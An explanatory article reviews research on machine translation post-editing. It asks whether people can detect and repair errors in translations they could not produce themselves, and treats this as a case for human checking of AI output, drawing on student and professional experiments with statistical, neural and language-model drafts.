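# Machine translation post-editing and whether checking a translation requires the skill to produce one

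## How machine translations are checked, and what this can show about checking AI output

In machine translation post-editing, a person corrects a translation drafted by software. The post-editor usually views the original text and the draft side by side, looking for errors and fixing them. According to O'Brien's encyclopedia entry *Post-editing*, machine translation became good enough for workplaces only in the 1980s, and accounts of post-editing in practice date from about then. The post-editor is typically a trained translator. But an engineer with decent English may also correct a machine-translated manual, and a nurse may have to decide whether to give a patient a machine-translated leaflet in a language the nurse cannot read.

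Whether these people can check a translation they could not have written is a practical question for anyone who uses machine translation. It is also a fairly clean example of the more general question of whether a person can verify an AI system's work without being able to do that work.

### One sentence, from draft to final text

Nunziatini and Marg (2020), in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, print a sentence from the online help pages of a client of Welocalize, the translation company where they work. The English is the source text, meaning the text that someone wants in another language:

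- "Change the size of the logo on the traveler ticket if desired."

The machine's draft in Spanish was:

- "Si lo deseas, cambia el tamaño del logotipo de la entrada del viajero."

Spanish has an informal and a formal "you", and the draft uses the informal one. The client wanted the formal one, so the post-editor changed *deseas* to *desea* and *cambia* to *cambie*. That produced the final target text, the translation that readers get:

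- "Si lo desea, cambie el tamaño del logotipo de la entrada del viajero."

The post-edit changes two letters. A translator working from scratch deals with a source and a target, whereas a post-editor must keep three texts in mind (the source, the draft and the final version).

This draft was accurate, and a reader who did not know the client's wishes would have found nothing wrong with it. If it had read *cambia la tamaño*, any reader of Spanish could have seen the mistake without looking at the English, because *tamaño* is masculine and the article is feminine. This is a fluency error, a fault in the target language. A draft that read *cambia el color del logotipo*, "change the colour of the logo", would have been faultless Spanish, and a reader would have had to compare it with the English, or know the software well, to notice the mistake. This is an accuracy error: the translation changes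 the meaning of the source text, leaves part of it out or adds to it.

The 2018 draft error typology of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, which lists over 100 types of fault, makes the same distinction. A checker can assess accuracy only by comparing the target text with the source, but can assess fluency without knowing that the text is a translation. One of its examples is the English sentence "I cannot recommend this too highly", which can be read as strong praise or as a lack of it. The sentence is a mistranslation if the original was plain praise, but the translator has introduced no error if the original was just as ambiguous.

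Transius, a centre for legal and institutional translation at the University of Geneva, lists accuracy errors such as unjustified omissions and additions, opposite meanings, and wrong figures, dates or names. *R3S* (2026), a paper on training language models in several languages, gives a subtler example, a Korean translation of a mathematics problem in which "parallelogram" became "quadrilateral". The new word looks normal in a geometry problem, but it changes the problem.

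Readers can notice some accuracy errors without seeing the source text. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) includes a sentence about a cat that protects "her pups", and a reader would suspect that the word should be "kittens". It also includes a draft about a report that "reiterates the instinct of modern language into the primary school curriculum". Anyone can see that this is wrong, but far fewer people could tell from the English alone that the sentence should be about bringing modern languages back into primary schools. Noticing that a passage is wrong (detection) is therefore different from replacing it with a right one (repair), and studies score the two separately.

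### The systems and the levels of correction

Studies of people checking machine translation cover three generations of software. Statistical systems, dominant until about 2016, learned from large collections of existing translations which phrases tend to correspond, then assembled their output from those phrases, often with awkward joins. Neural systems pass the whole sentence through one network, which generates the translation word by word, and the result reads much more smoothly. Large language models, the newest kind, are general text generators that translate on request and can take instructions about tone or audience. The generation matters a good deal when interpreting the studies, because a checker who did well on clumsy statistical output may have relied on the clumsiness to find errors, and could do worse on a draft that reads well throughout.

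*Translation services* (2017), the post-editing standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing aims at a product comparable to human translation, and light post-editing aims at "a merely comprehensible text". O'Brien finds this distinction hard to apply. In her example, a draft says teachers "could be training" to integrate languages in "early learn settings". Two quick corrections fix it, which sounds like light post-editing, but someone following the usual guidelines for light post-editing would probably leave both errors alone because the sentence is already understandable.

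Nunziatini and Marg add that "light" and "full" describe the quality of the final text, though people often take them to describe how much the post-editor changes. A good draft may need very few changes to reach the full level. Nunziatini and Marg also find that definitions vary from company to company, but guidelines mostly agree that both levels require accuracy. Under the guidelines of the industry body TAUS, which O'Brien reproduces, post-editors at both levels must get the meaning right and make sure that nothing has been added or left out. Light post-editing relaxes the demands on style.

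Revision resembles post-editing but is older and applies to human translations. A second person checks the translation against the source text and corrects it. ISO's *Translation services — Requirements for translation services* (2015) separates revision, which is bilingual, from review, in which a subject specialist reads only the target text. But ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2019) notes that practitioners use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably, so a report that somebody "reviewed" a translation does not show whether that person looked at the original.

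### Three versions of the claim

The claim "you have to be able to do it to check it" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. Translation competence, the ability to produce a good translation from scratch, is central to this claim. Researchers measure it with a translation task or infer it from a qualification.

1. The strict claim: a checker must be able to produce the work. Only someone who could have translated the text well can reliably find what is wrong with a translation and put it right.
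2. The partial claim: a checker needs some of the producer's skills. Knowing both languages might be enough, for instance, or knowing the target language and the subject.
3. The aided claim: a checker needs none of the producer's skills if given the right aids, such as a second translation, a warning or an explanation.

O'Brien reports a common view that matches the strict claim, that a good post-editor must first be a good translator, and ISO's 2015 standard includes this requirement in its rules for revisers. She has some doubt about it, based on her intuition rather than a finding, because she thinks some great translators are poor revisers and some great revisers are poor translators. Only the second group would count against the strict claim, since they would show that checking doesn't require translation competence, while the first group shows only that this competence isn't sufficient.

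Researchers can test the strict claim by giving the same drafts to people who differ in translation competence. If clearly weaker translators find and repair as many errors as stronger ones, the claim is false for that kind of text. Researchers can test the partial claim by taking away one thing at a time, such as the source text, training, or subject knowledge, and seeing what the checker then misses. They can test the aided claim by giving an aid to someone who cannot read one of the languages and comparing that person's decisions with those a competent bilingual would have made.

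Whether checking a translation requires the skill to produce one may well depend on the task. Bringing a contract up to publication standard and deciding whether a short message is safe to send both count as checking, but there is no obvious reason they should require the same abilities.

The question matters more as machines take over the drafting. Olohan (2021) observes in *Post-editing* that some professional translators already work more often on machine output. If only people who can produce a translation can check one, those who stop drafting may in time lose the ability to check, and nobody else can replace them. Otherwise, many more people could supervise AI output than could produce it.

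### Who does the checking

| Checker | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | Both texts, and so errors of accuracy and of fluency | Find errors, repair them, and translate afresh where the draft is useless |
| Trainee translator | Both texts, with less practice in comparing them | The same tasks, with translation competence still developing |
| Bilingual non-translator | Both texts, without training or professional experience in translation | Compare and correct, with no taught method for either |
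| Subject expert | The target text, the source text if they read its language, and whether the content makes sense in the field | Correct terms and impossible statements; check the rest only if bilingual |
| Reader of the target language only | The target text: fluency errors, and accuracy errors that make it implausible | Repair the language and guess at the meaning |
| Reader of the source language only | The source text; nothing of use in the translation itself | Accept, reject or reword the source and try again, relying on aids |

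The rows overlap in practice. A subject expert may be an excellent bilingual or may read only the target language, and studies differ in which they recruit. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), for example, compares specialists in natural language processing with translators. A subject expert might help with the word *entrada* in the Spanish sentence above. Spanish speakers generally use it for a ticket to a museum or a show, while a train ticket would be a *billete* or a *boleto*. The right word for the help page depends on what the client sells, which is not clear from the English sentence alone.

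The tasks in the last two rows have their own names. Monolingual post-editing means correcting a machine translation without using the source text, either because the researchers withhold it or because the person correcting the translation cannot read it. A person who reads only the source language can ask for a back-translation, in which a translator or a program translates the text back into the source language for comparison with the original. Another aid is quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is, or where its errors are, without a human translation to compare it with.

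### What makes translation a good test, and where it falls short

Translation is a useful case partly because translators have revised each other's work for much longer than they have corrected machines, and the trade has built up degrees, examinations, guidelines and lists of errors. Researchers can therefore establish who can produce a translation separately from who can check one, which they must do to test the strict claim that checking a translation requires the skill to produce one. They can also recruit people who have only some of a translator's skills, since many people know both languages but have never translated, or know the subject and only one of the languages.

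Another advantage is that the checker can compare the translation with the source text, which specifies in some detail what the translation should convey. Someone checking an AI system's answer to an open question has no such document. Because the two texts are separate, an experimenter can also control what the checker sees by withholding one of them.

Researchers can also count errors in a translation. They can plant a known number in a draft and record how many a checker finds, how many the checker fixes, and how many correct passages the checker makes worse. Scoring schemes exist for errors that nobody planted. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* gives an example from the American Translators Association in which a translation with two minor errors at one point each and three moderate errors at two points each scores eight points, and any score above 18 fails. Software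 can also compute the edit distance between the draft and the final text, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Edit distance measures how much the checker changed but doesn't measure whether the changes were right, so a checker who misses every error can get the same score of zero as one who correctly leaves a perfect draft alone.

The main difficulty is that a text often has no single right translation. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *MT-R1-Zero* when they tried to train a translation model by a method that had worked for mathematics and programming, where a simple rule can determine whether an answer is correct. They had to use automatic quality scores instead. In studies of human checkers, some edits are neither corrections nor mistakes, because the checker merely preferred another wording. The person who decides which edits are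 of this kind usually has translation competence. This is mildly circular, since untrained checkers are then measured against the judgement of trained ones. Planting errors in the translation largely avoids this problem, but errors that a researcher invents may be easier or harder to spot than those a current system makes.

A checker also can't run a translation to see whether it works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, points out that when software converts a program from one programming language to another, compiling and testing the result can often verify that it still behaves as before. A person can do that with little understanding of the new code, provided that somebody has written good tests. The closest equivalent in translation is an automatic score, but COMET, a widely used one, rated the version of the Korean geometry problem with "quadrilateral" above the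 precise translation. Errors in a translated manual may come to light when a reader follows it and something breaks, but that is too late to help the checker. Findings about translation should therefore apply best to AI output that a person has to judge by reading it against a source, such as a summary of a document. They apply less well to code that comes with good tests, where checking may take less of the producer's skill, and to open-ended advice, where it may take more.

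## Finding an error and repairing it: how far each depends on the ability to translate

Someone checking a translation reads the draft, compares it with the source text, notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, decides whether to change it and, if so, writes something better. A person could be good at the early steps and poor at the last one, so the claim that only someone who can translate can check a translation may be true of some steps and false of others.

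### One phrase, step by step

An article in a Flemish newspaper introduces a law professor as *de man van PS-kopstuk Laurette Onkelinx*, the husband of a leading figure in the PS, Belgium's French-speaking Socialist Party. The neural translation program DeepL translated this as *l'homme de la coupe PS Laurette Onkelinx*, roughly "the man of the PS cup Laurette Onkelinx". For *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees* (2023), Robert, Schrijver and Ureel gave this draft to a group of students to correct.

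A reader with no Dutch would notice *la coupe PS*, because it makes no sense in French, but could more easily miss *l'homme*. To be sure that the professor is the politician's husband, the checker has to look at the Dutch, where *man* means both "man" and "husband". The Dutch also helps explain the first error. *Kop* means "head" in *kopstuk*, but on its own it can mean "cup", which is probably where *coupe* came from.

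The checker must then decide whether to intervene. The students were instructed to do a full post-edit, to the standard of a native speaker, but even a light post-edit would have to correct the cup, because the meaning is wrong. Another sentence in the same draft is less clear-cut. In the Dutch, accusations are flying back and forth between Flemish and Walloon politicians. In DeepL's French, the accusations "font déjà des allers et retours", as if they were making return trips. Readers would understand this, so a light post-editor could leave it alone, but a full post-editor should probably change it.

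Rewriting comes last, and more than one version would work, such as *Le mari de Laurette Onkelinx, figure de proue du PS* or *l'époux de la socialiste Laurette Onkelinx*.

### Which steps require generating a translation

Pym (2003), in *Redefining translation competence in an electronic age*, defines translation competence as the ability to generate more than one viable target text for a source text and the ability to select one of them "quickly and with justified confidence". Pym deliberately leaves out grammar, terminology and computer skills because, although translators need them, they are not specific to translating.

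His example comes from a class translating a Spanish text about students who have studied abroad and must *convalidar u homologar* their studies. The class soon found that "accreditation" is the general English term, and that Spanish officials use one verb for degrees and diplomas and the other for individual courses. But the class could not settle on a translation until it considered who would read the text. Readers who needed accreditation would want both Spanish terms and an explanation of each, while the English word would be enough for everyone else.

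A checker starts with one translation, produced by another person or a machine. They can notice that "the PS cup" is nonsense, and reject it, without thinking of a replacement. Deciding whether to intervene resembles Pym's second ability, selection, except that the checker has only one version to select from unless they think of others. It is hard, for example, to judge whether the return trips are worth changing without a better phrase in mind.

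Rewriting requires generating a translation, with an exception that follows from Pym's definition of translation competence. On a strict reading, he writes, the definition does not cover cases where only one rendering is acceptable. Correcting a wrong figure or place name would then require care and the ability to read the source text, but no translation competence in his sense.

Comparing a draft with its source may or may not require the ability to translate. A checker might understand both texts and judge whether they mean the same, which requires only comprehension, or might translate the source sentence mentally and compare the draft with the result. Robert and colleagues' account of revision allows for detection by "anticipation and/or comparison". If anticipation means forming an expectation of what the translation should say, then detection already involves some production. Checkers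 may well differ in how they compare. *Translation Revision*, a study that recorded the screens of nine revisers, linked the highest detection scores with a variety of procedures.

### What the competence models assume

Models of the skills a reviser or post-editor needs give translation competence different roles. According to Sulyok's *Fókuszban a kompetenciák* (2026), Hansen's 2008 model treats the competences of translators and revisers as basically separate, with some overlap. A 2017 model from Robert's group at the University of Antwerp has nine connected components. The central one is strategic and covers choosing a procedure, reading to evaluate, detecting problems, solving them and making only the necessary changes.

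Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra (2021), as summarised by Robert and colleagues, depict post-editing competence as a house. The foundation is translation competence, which includes knowledge of both languages, world knowledge and research skills. Three pillars stand on it: handling errors, engineering machine translation systems, and advising clients. The roof consists of softer skills such as assessing risk. Spotting and correcting errors belong to the same pillar, so in this model both depend on translation competence. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra expect post-editors to be skilled translators.

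The house model therefore comes close to the strict claim, while Hansen's model leaves more room for a checker with only some of a translator's skills. But these models are not findings, and they were not developed independently. The Antwerp group started from existing models of translation competence, and Nitzke and her colleagues started from those models and the Antwerp one. When two of them agree that a reviser must be able to translate, this may only be because they drew on the same earlier work. Pym complained in 2003 that such models keep acquiring components, and that the components tend to match what the theorists' own institutions teach.

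Wang, Cui and Xu start from the same assumption in *Do Translation and Post-editing Competences Develop in Synchrony?*, which tracked 90 students working with English and Chinese. They describe post-editing competence as building on translation competence but requiring additional skills.

Researchers have tested parts of the Antwerp model. In *Conceptualising translation revision competence*, a pilot study with 21 master's students, those with revision training used the same tools as the others, but differently. This supports one component of the model but doesn't show that revisers need to be able to translate. The review *Empirical studies of revision* gives a good reason to test the rest: what revisers actually do may have little to do with what people believe they do or what they say they do.

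### What eleven students detected and solved

Robert and colleagues' 2023 experiment is unusual because the same people translated, revised and post-edited. They were 11 master's students of translation at Antwerp, native speakers of Dutch working into French, their second language. In June 2019, as the final assessment of a course covering all three skills, each student revised a human translation, post-edited a DeepL translation and translated a third text from scratch. The texts were 250 to 300 words long. The students could use two dictionaries and a writing-assistance program but not the internet, which would have let them use machine translation for all three tasks.

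For the revision task, the researchers took a published translation of an article about unpaid bills and planted 13 errors of the kind Flemish students typically make in French. The text the students received has *Les problème*, for example, without the plural *s*. It also has a garbled statistic. In the Dutch text, the number of households with payment problems is 0.62 out of every ten in Wallonia and 0.79 in Flanders, but the French text has 0.62 for Flanders and 7.9 for Wallonia.

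The researchers searched the DeepL output, in which they had planted nothing, for errors they thought the students should be able to correct, and found 18. A professional translator whose first language is French had identified all 13 errors planted elsewhere, but she and the researchers agreed on only 16 of the 18 in the DeepL output.

An error counted as detected if the student tried to change it, and as solved if the change was correct. The table gives the average scores and their correlation with the quality of the students' own translations. The correlation is Spearman's rho, which is 1 if the students rank in the same order in checking as in translating, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

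| Score | Average | Correlation with translation quality | Plausible range with 11 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision: errors detected | 66.4% | .709 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
| Revision: errors solved | 62.9% | .551 | −0.07 to 0.87 |
| Post-editing: errors detected | 48.3% | .298 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| Post-editing: errors solved | 25.6% | .755 | 0.28 to 0.93 |

The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% intervals calculated with Fisher's z, a standard method for estimating the uncertainty of a correlation. They are not from the paper.

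In revision, the students solved about 95% of the errors they detected, but in post-editing they solved only about half. The detected errors they left unsolved in post-editing were mostly errors of meaning. Seven of the 16 DeepL errors concerned accuracy or content, and the students detected 55% of these but solved only 16%. They detected 43% of the nine language errors and solved 33%. So although they detected errors of meaning at least as often as errors of language, they solved fewer than a third of the meaning errors they detected, compared with about three quarters of the language errors.

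This is the clearest sign in the data that students can find an error and still fail to repair it. It also fits the distinction between repairs that require writing new text and repairs that don't. Adding an *s* to *problème* takes a moment, whereas replacing "the PS cup" means writing a new phrase in French, which was a second language for these students. Students working into Dutch might have repaired far more.

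The difference between revision and post-editing is harder to interpret. Robert and colleagues point out that the revision text contained spelling and grammar errors, which DeepL didn't make, and that errors typical of non-native writers may be easier to spot than those in neural output. Some of the difference is also probably due to haste. The students spent an average of 88 minutes on revision and only 53 on post-editing. All of them had chosen to revise first, and after they had spent a long time on it, their teacher reminded them that two tasks remained. Students who spent longer on post-editing detected more errors (rho .665).

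The gap may also be out of date. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?*, note that some scholars think revision and post-editing are becoming more alike as neural translation improves.

### Whether detection depends on the ability to translate

The better translators among the 11 students corrected more of DeepL's errors but did not reliably detect more of them. Robert and colleagues tentatively conclude that detecting problems is a core skill in both revision and post-editing, and that translation competence helps students solve the problems they have detected. If so, the strict claim would apply only to repair, because people who translate badly could still find errors and pass them to someone who translates well.

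The sample is too small to support this conclusion. A correlation of 0.298 among 11 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.76, so detecting errors in post-editing might be unrelated to translation ability or might depend on it heavily. A study would need about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Robert and colleagues themselves call their results "more indicative than confirmatory".

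In the revision task, detecting errors correlated with translation quality at .709, more strongly than solving them did (.551). Anyone who thinks detection is separate from production has to explain why it seemed to depend on translation competence in revision but not in the other task.

One possible explanation is that the researchers planted mistakes that Flemish students tend to make themselves. A student who believes that a wrong construction is correct French will write it in a translation and also overlook it in somebody else's, which by itself would produce a correlation between translating and detecting. Noticing an error that no student would make, such as calling a politician a cup, may depend more on attention or time than on the ability to translate. The study can't test this explanation, but it suggests that how far checking requires the ability to translate may depend on whether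 the checker and the draft's author tend to make the same mistakes.

The link between translating well and repairing machine output looks firmer than the link between translating and revising. Robert and colleagues also calculated scores per hour of work, because students took different amounts of time. On those scores, the correlations between translation and revision fell to .073 for solving errors and .164 for detecting them, while the correlation between translation and solving DeepL's errors rose to .820. The paper uses one-tailed significance tests, which check for a relationship in one direction only. In a two-tailed test, the correlation of .551 between translation and solving errors in revision would miss the usual threshold, but the .755 for post-editing would pass.

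The detection score also leaves out unnecessary changes and newly introduced errors, so a student who changed every phrase in the draft would detect 100% of the errors. Robert and colleagues excluded both from the main scores because they wanted to measure the students' potential to find problems. This is reasonable for a teacher, but someone who wants to know whether a checker can tell good passages from bad ones also needs to know how often the checker changes good passages.

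In *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees*, Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2022) had already scored the same students' corrections in seven ways. Subtracting the errors that students introduced lowered the revision score from 63% to 47%, equivalent to about two new errors per student, and the post-editing score from 26% to 20%, equivalent to about one. None of the seven scores penalised harmless but unnecessary changes.

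The 2022 paper contains some support for treating detection as a separate skill. In revision, all seven scores correlated with each other, so a student who did well on one tended to do well on the rest. In post-editing, the detection score correlated significantly with only three of the other six, so the students who were good at finding DeepL's errors were not always good at dealing with them. This is not independent confirmation, because the same 11 students produced both sets of results.

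### Putting the diagnosis into words

The students had to comment on each change, naming the type of problem from a list they had practised with in class. Robert and colleagues required this because Robert and Brunette (2016) had found that revisers tend to detect more problems when they say aloud what is wrong.

In revision, the number of correct justifications correlated strongly with the scores for detecting errors (rho = .801) and solving them (rho = .843). In post-editing, it correlated with detection (rho = .762) but not significantly with solving (rho = .369). Robert and colleagues take this as an argument for making trainees justify their changes. The post-editing figures also fit the idea that a student may be able to diagnose a problem without being able to write the correction.

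However, students can only justify changes they have made, so those who find more errors have more chances to write a correct justification. The number of errors found and the number of correct justifications would therefore rise together even if writing justifications had no effect. This experiment had no comparison group of students who didn't write justifications, so it can't show that explaining errors helps checkers find more of them.

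### Whether good translators are good revisers

Sulyok studied a similar question with nine people working from English into Hungarian: three first-year master's students of translation and interpreting, three second-year students and three practising translators. Each translated one text, post-edited a DeepL draft of another and revised a human translation of a third. The texts covered social science subjects and were 344 to 385 words long. Participants had unlimited time and could use any tools except machine translation.

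Sulyok marked the results with the error scheme of a Hungarian translators' examination, counting five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The post-editing draft started with 104 error points and the revision draft with 169. Post-editing reduced the total by 6% to 62%, depending on the participant, and revision by 24% to 92%. Eight of the nine participants did better in revision, as the Antwerp students had. But the two drafts again contained different errors, and the larger number of errors in the revision draft may have made improvement easier.

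Skill in translation, post-editing and revision did not develop in parallel. First-year students made the most errors in translation, and their post-edited texts were also the weakest, although the difference was smaller. The groups' revision results overlapped, and no group stood out. One practising translator revised unusually badly and was the only participant to do better in post-editing. Another revised best, leaving only 14 of the 169 points uncorrected. Sulyok concludes that a strong translator can be a weak reviser.

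The overlap in revision doesn't show that weaker translators revise as well as stronger ones. Each group had only three members, so one person's bad day could change the result, and the worst revised text came from a first-year student.

Sulyok's scores also describe the finished text, so they combine detection, repair and any damage the checker did. Both drafts started with four minor errors of meaning. In revision, five of the nine participants ended up with more than four, and one of them had nine. The practising translator with the poor revision score had made more minor errors of meaning than anyone else when translating, but left neither draft with more than it started with.

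In one of the errors the participants had to notice, DeepL left out the Hungarian word for "prepare" when translating "meant to help prisoners prepare for release", so the text was about helping prisoners to be released. Sulyok thinks a human translator would probably not have made this mistake, and that a post-editor has to be alert to catch it because the sentence seems to make sense. Repairing the omission takes little writing skill, so almost all the difficulty is in comparing the Hungarian with the English closely enough to notice it.

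Another approach is to ask which abilities are associated with good performance in each task. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, followed two groups of trainees, one translating and one post-editing, and measured their beliefs about translation, competence in the source language and knowledge of the subject, all of which both tasks are supposed to require. At the end of the second year, such abilities were much more weakly related to performance among the translators than among the post-editors. The only significant correlation in the translating group was between beliefs and accuracy errors. This is some reason to think that post-editing draws on abilities that don't amount to translation competence as a whole. But different people did the two tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the best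 translators would also have been the best post-editors.

Sulyok's results give a little support to O'Brien's suspicion that some great translators are poor revisers, but this does not refute the strict claim. A counterexample would be a weak translator who finds and repairs errors as well as a strong one, and neither Sulyok nor Robert and colleagues report a clear case. The Antwerp students' results suggest that few weak translators repair machine output as well as strong ones do.

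All 20 people in those two studies were translators or trainee translators. Their translation competence probably varied much less than that of bilinguals in general, and a narrow range usually weakens a correlation. A weak translator on a master's course may still translate better than most bilinguals.

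## Why fluent machine output makes errors harder to find

How many errors a checker finds depends on the draft as well as the checker. The broken grammar of statistical systems often prompted the checker to look at the source text. A fluent draft gives no such signal, so the checker has to compare every sentence with the source.

### One mistranslation in clumsy and fluent form

According to an English Wikipedia article on Steve Jobs, Apple failed to deliver a new operating system, and in 1996 "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer". Amelio was Apple's chief executive, and he turned to NeXT for software. Google's neural system translated "turned to" into Japanese as *tenshin shi*, as if Amelio had changed jobs. Back in English, the sentence ends roughly like this:

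- Gil Amelio moved to NeXT Computer, and its NeXTSTEP platform later served as the foundation of Mac OS X.

Here is an invented clumsy version of the same mistake:

- "Gil Amelio NeXT Computer to moving, platform of NeXTSTEP Mac OS X's foundation it became."

A post-editor has to rewrite the clumsy sentence and will probably read the English to do so. They may then notice that "moved" is wrong. The fluent sentence needs no rewriting, and its meaning is plausible because executives do change jobs. Only someone who compares the verbs or knows Apple's history will catch the mistake.

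A little direct evidence suggests that awkward wording prompts editing. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human editors changed 52.2% of draft segments and were slightly more likely to change the more literal ones. The correlation is very small, so literal wording can be only one of many reasons editors make changes.

### A student experiment repeated with neural output

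The Amelio sentence comes from an experiment by Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*. In 2014 he asked 43 students at two Japanese universities to post-edit Google's statistical translation of an English text into Japanese. In 2017 he gave Google's neural translation of the same 486 words to 28 students at Kansai University. Both groups had similar English scores and were taking a practical translation course, but were not translation majors. The course spent only two or three of its 15 sessions on post-editing.

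| | Statistical draft (2014) | Neural draft (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors left by the average student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Range between students | 41–93% | 40–90% |
| Amount of editing, from 0 to 1 | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| Perceived effort, if translating from scratch is 100 | 75.1 | 79.1 |

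The students' final texts were better when they started from the neural draft, with fewer than half as many major errors. But they corrected a smaller share of the draft's errors, and they found the work about as tiring although they changed less. They also fell short of the 85% correction rate that Yamada uses as the professional standard. That rate comes from Comparin and Mendes's study of English–Italian business translation, so it describes how one group of post-editors performed and isn't an established standard for Japanese.

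Yamada attributes the poorer correction rate to the kinds of errors in the neural draft. In the students' own translations, 42% of errors were distortions of meaning, and the neural draft had a similar mix of errors. The statistical draft also had many untranslated words, wrong particles and faulty syntax, which the students could easily see and fix. The students' strengths therefore matched the statistical system's weaknesses more closely than the neural system's. This fits one possible explanation of the Antwerp students' revision scores, that checkers overlook the mistakes they would make themselves.

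The Amelio segment, one of 26 in the text, accounted for 38% of the errors the students left. They edited it less than average, which suggests that most of them never noticed the problem. Another 14% were in a segment that said Jobs was "credited" as executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the draft mistranslated as his becoming a member of something. The students noticed something was wrong and edited this segment more than average, but they couldn't correct it. Some changed it to say that he had invested money.

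Yamada concludes that post-editing neural output requires almost the same competence as translating from scratch, which is close to the strict claim, and that students need translation training to learn to focus on mistranslations. In 2014 he had found that students with poor translation grades were poor post-editors, but that good grades did not guarantee good post-editing. He did not repeat that comparison with neural output, and he had no group with more training to compare the students with, so he inferred the need for training from the errors the students missed.

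The drop in the correction rate is also less certain than it looks. Yamada describes it as not significant in the paper's conclusion, and with only ten major errors in the neural draft, one or two difficult sentences can change the rate a lot. The two segments with the most remaining errors in 2017 had also been the worst in 2014. The neural system may have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones, in which case the correction rate would fall even if no error had become harder to find. If the ten neural errors were all among the original 31, and students missed 3.2 of them in both years, then the 2014 students missed 3.7 of the other 21, or 18%, compared with 32% of the ten that remained.

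### More idiomatic drafts from a language model

Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, came closer to isolating fluency. They had GPT-5 translate the same 594-word British editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French expressions and no phrasing copied from English. Twelve master's students each received one of the drafts at random and had 110 minutes to bring it up to full quality. All were native French speakers with extensive training in translation but little in post-editing. They could use the internet but not machine translation.

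Two experienced translators found 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the idiomatic one. The students who worked on the plain draft left 49.2% of its errors untouched and successfully corrected 30.6%. Those who worked on the idiomatic draft left 70.8% untouched, successfully corrected 15.2%, and made about a quarter fewer edits in total.

One error in the idiomatic draft was an omission. The editorial mentions a war that "has horrified European populations". The plain draft translated this accurately as *a horrifié les populations européennes*. The idiomatic draft had *a profondément choqué les opinions publiques*, "has deeply shocked public opinion", which is good French but leaves out "European". Three of the six students did not restore it.

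Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted the fluent draft too much, or that their attention drifted because it gave them so little to do. The difference between the groups is striking, but each had only six people and their results overlapped. One student with the plain draft missed about 77% of its errors, a higher share than four of the six students with the idiomatic draft missed in theirs. The drafts also contained different errors, and the annotators sometimes considered those in the idiomatic draft more serious. A cleaner test would put the same errors into a clumsy draft and a fluent one.

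Students may also over-edit a fluent draft. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 undergraduates post-edited ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a short German news text about inflation. Of the 132 problems and changes that the researchers recorded, 28.0% were harmless rewordings of acceptable passages, and 21.2% were new errors that the students had introduced. The researchers conclude that students trust fluent text with subtle distortions of meaning while also over-editing good passages. These students' German was only around lower intermediate level, so they probably found it much easier to judge the Spanish than to compare it with the German source.

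### Fewer errors to begin with, but a larger share missed

Earlier research was more reassuring about better machine translation. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) built nine statistical systems of decreasing quality by repeatedly halving their training text. Nine professional translators each post-edited output from all nine systems, which had translated news texts from English into Spanish. The researchers scored the systems with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. For each additional BLEU point, the translators spent about 0.16 seconds less per word, or 3–4% less time.

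The worst system also led to the worst final texts. About one in four of its sentences fell below the researchers' 95% quality threshold after post-editing, compared with about one in nine for the best system. The best final texts, however, came from the sixth-best system, and only the difference between that system and the worst was statistically significant. Nearly all the major errors that remained were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations, so even with clumsy drafts, professionals repaired the language more thoroughly than the meaning.

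These results are compatible with the student experiments, because the number of errors in the final text depends on two quantities:

errors left = errors in the draft × share the checker fails to correct

A better system reduces the number of errors in the draft but may increase the share that the checker fails to correct. The final text improves only if the number of errors falls by a larger factor than the share rises. The table applies this to the two student experiments and leaves out any new errors the students introduced.

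| Draft | Errors in the draft | Share not corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada, statistical (major errors only) | 31 | 22% | 6.9 |
| Yamada, neural (major errors only) | 10 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, plain | 31 | 69% | about 21 |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, idiomatic | 24 | 85% | about 20 |

In Yamada's experiment, the neural system's output had two thirds fewer major errors. The students would have had to miss about 69% of the remaining errors to lose that advantage, and they missed far fewer. In the French experiment, the idiomatic draft had about a quarter fewer errors, but the students corrected a smaller share of them, which cancelled out almost all of that advantage. A draft that is more fluent but not much more accurate may therefore be no better once a person has checked it.

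The link between better drafts and better final texts also looks weaker for professionals using neural systems. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* with over 30 professionals working from English into Czech. The translators made fewer changes to output from better systems, but BLEU scores did not reliably predict how long they took or how good their final translations were.

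### Anchoring on the draft

A checker who does read the source has usually seen a translation of it too, and this can influence what they consider. Litwin (2025), in *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, discusses the argument that the first version a translator sees limits the solutions they think of afterwards, which psychologists call anchoring.

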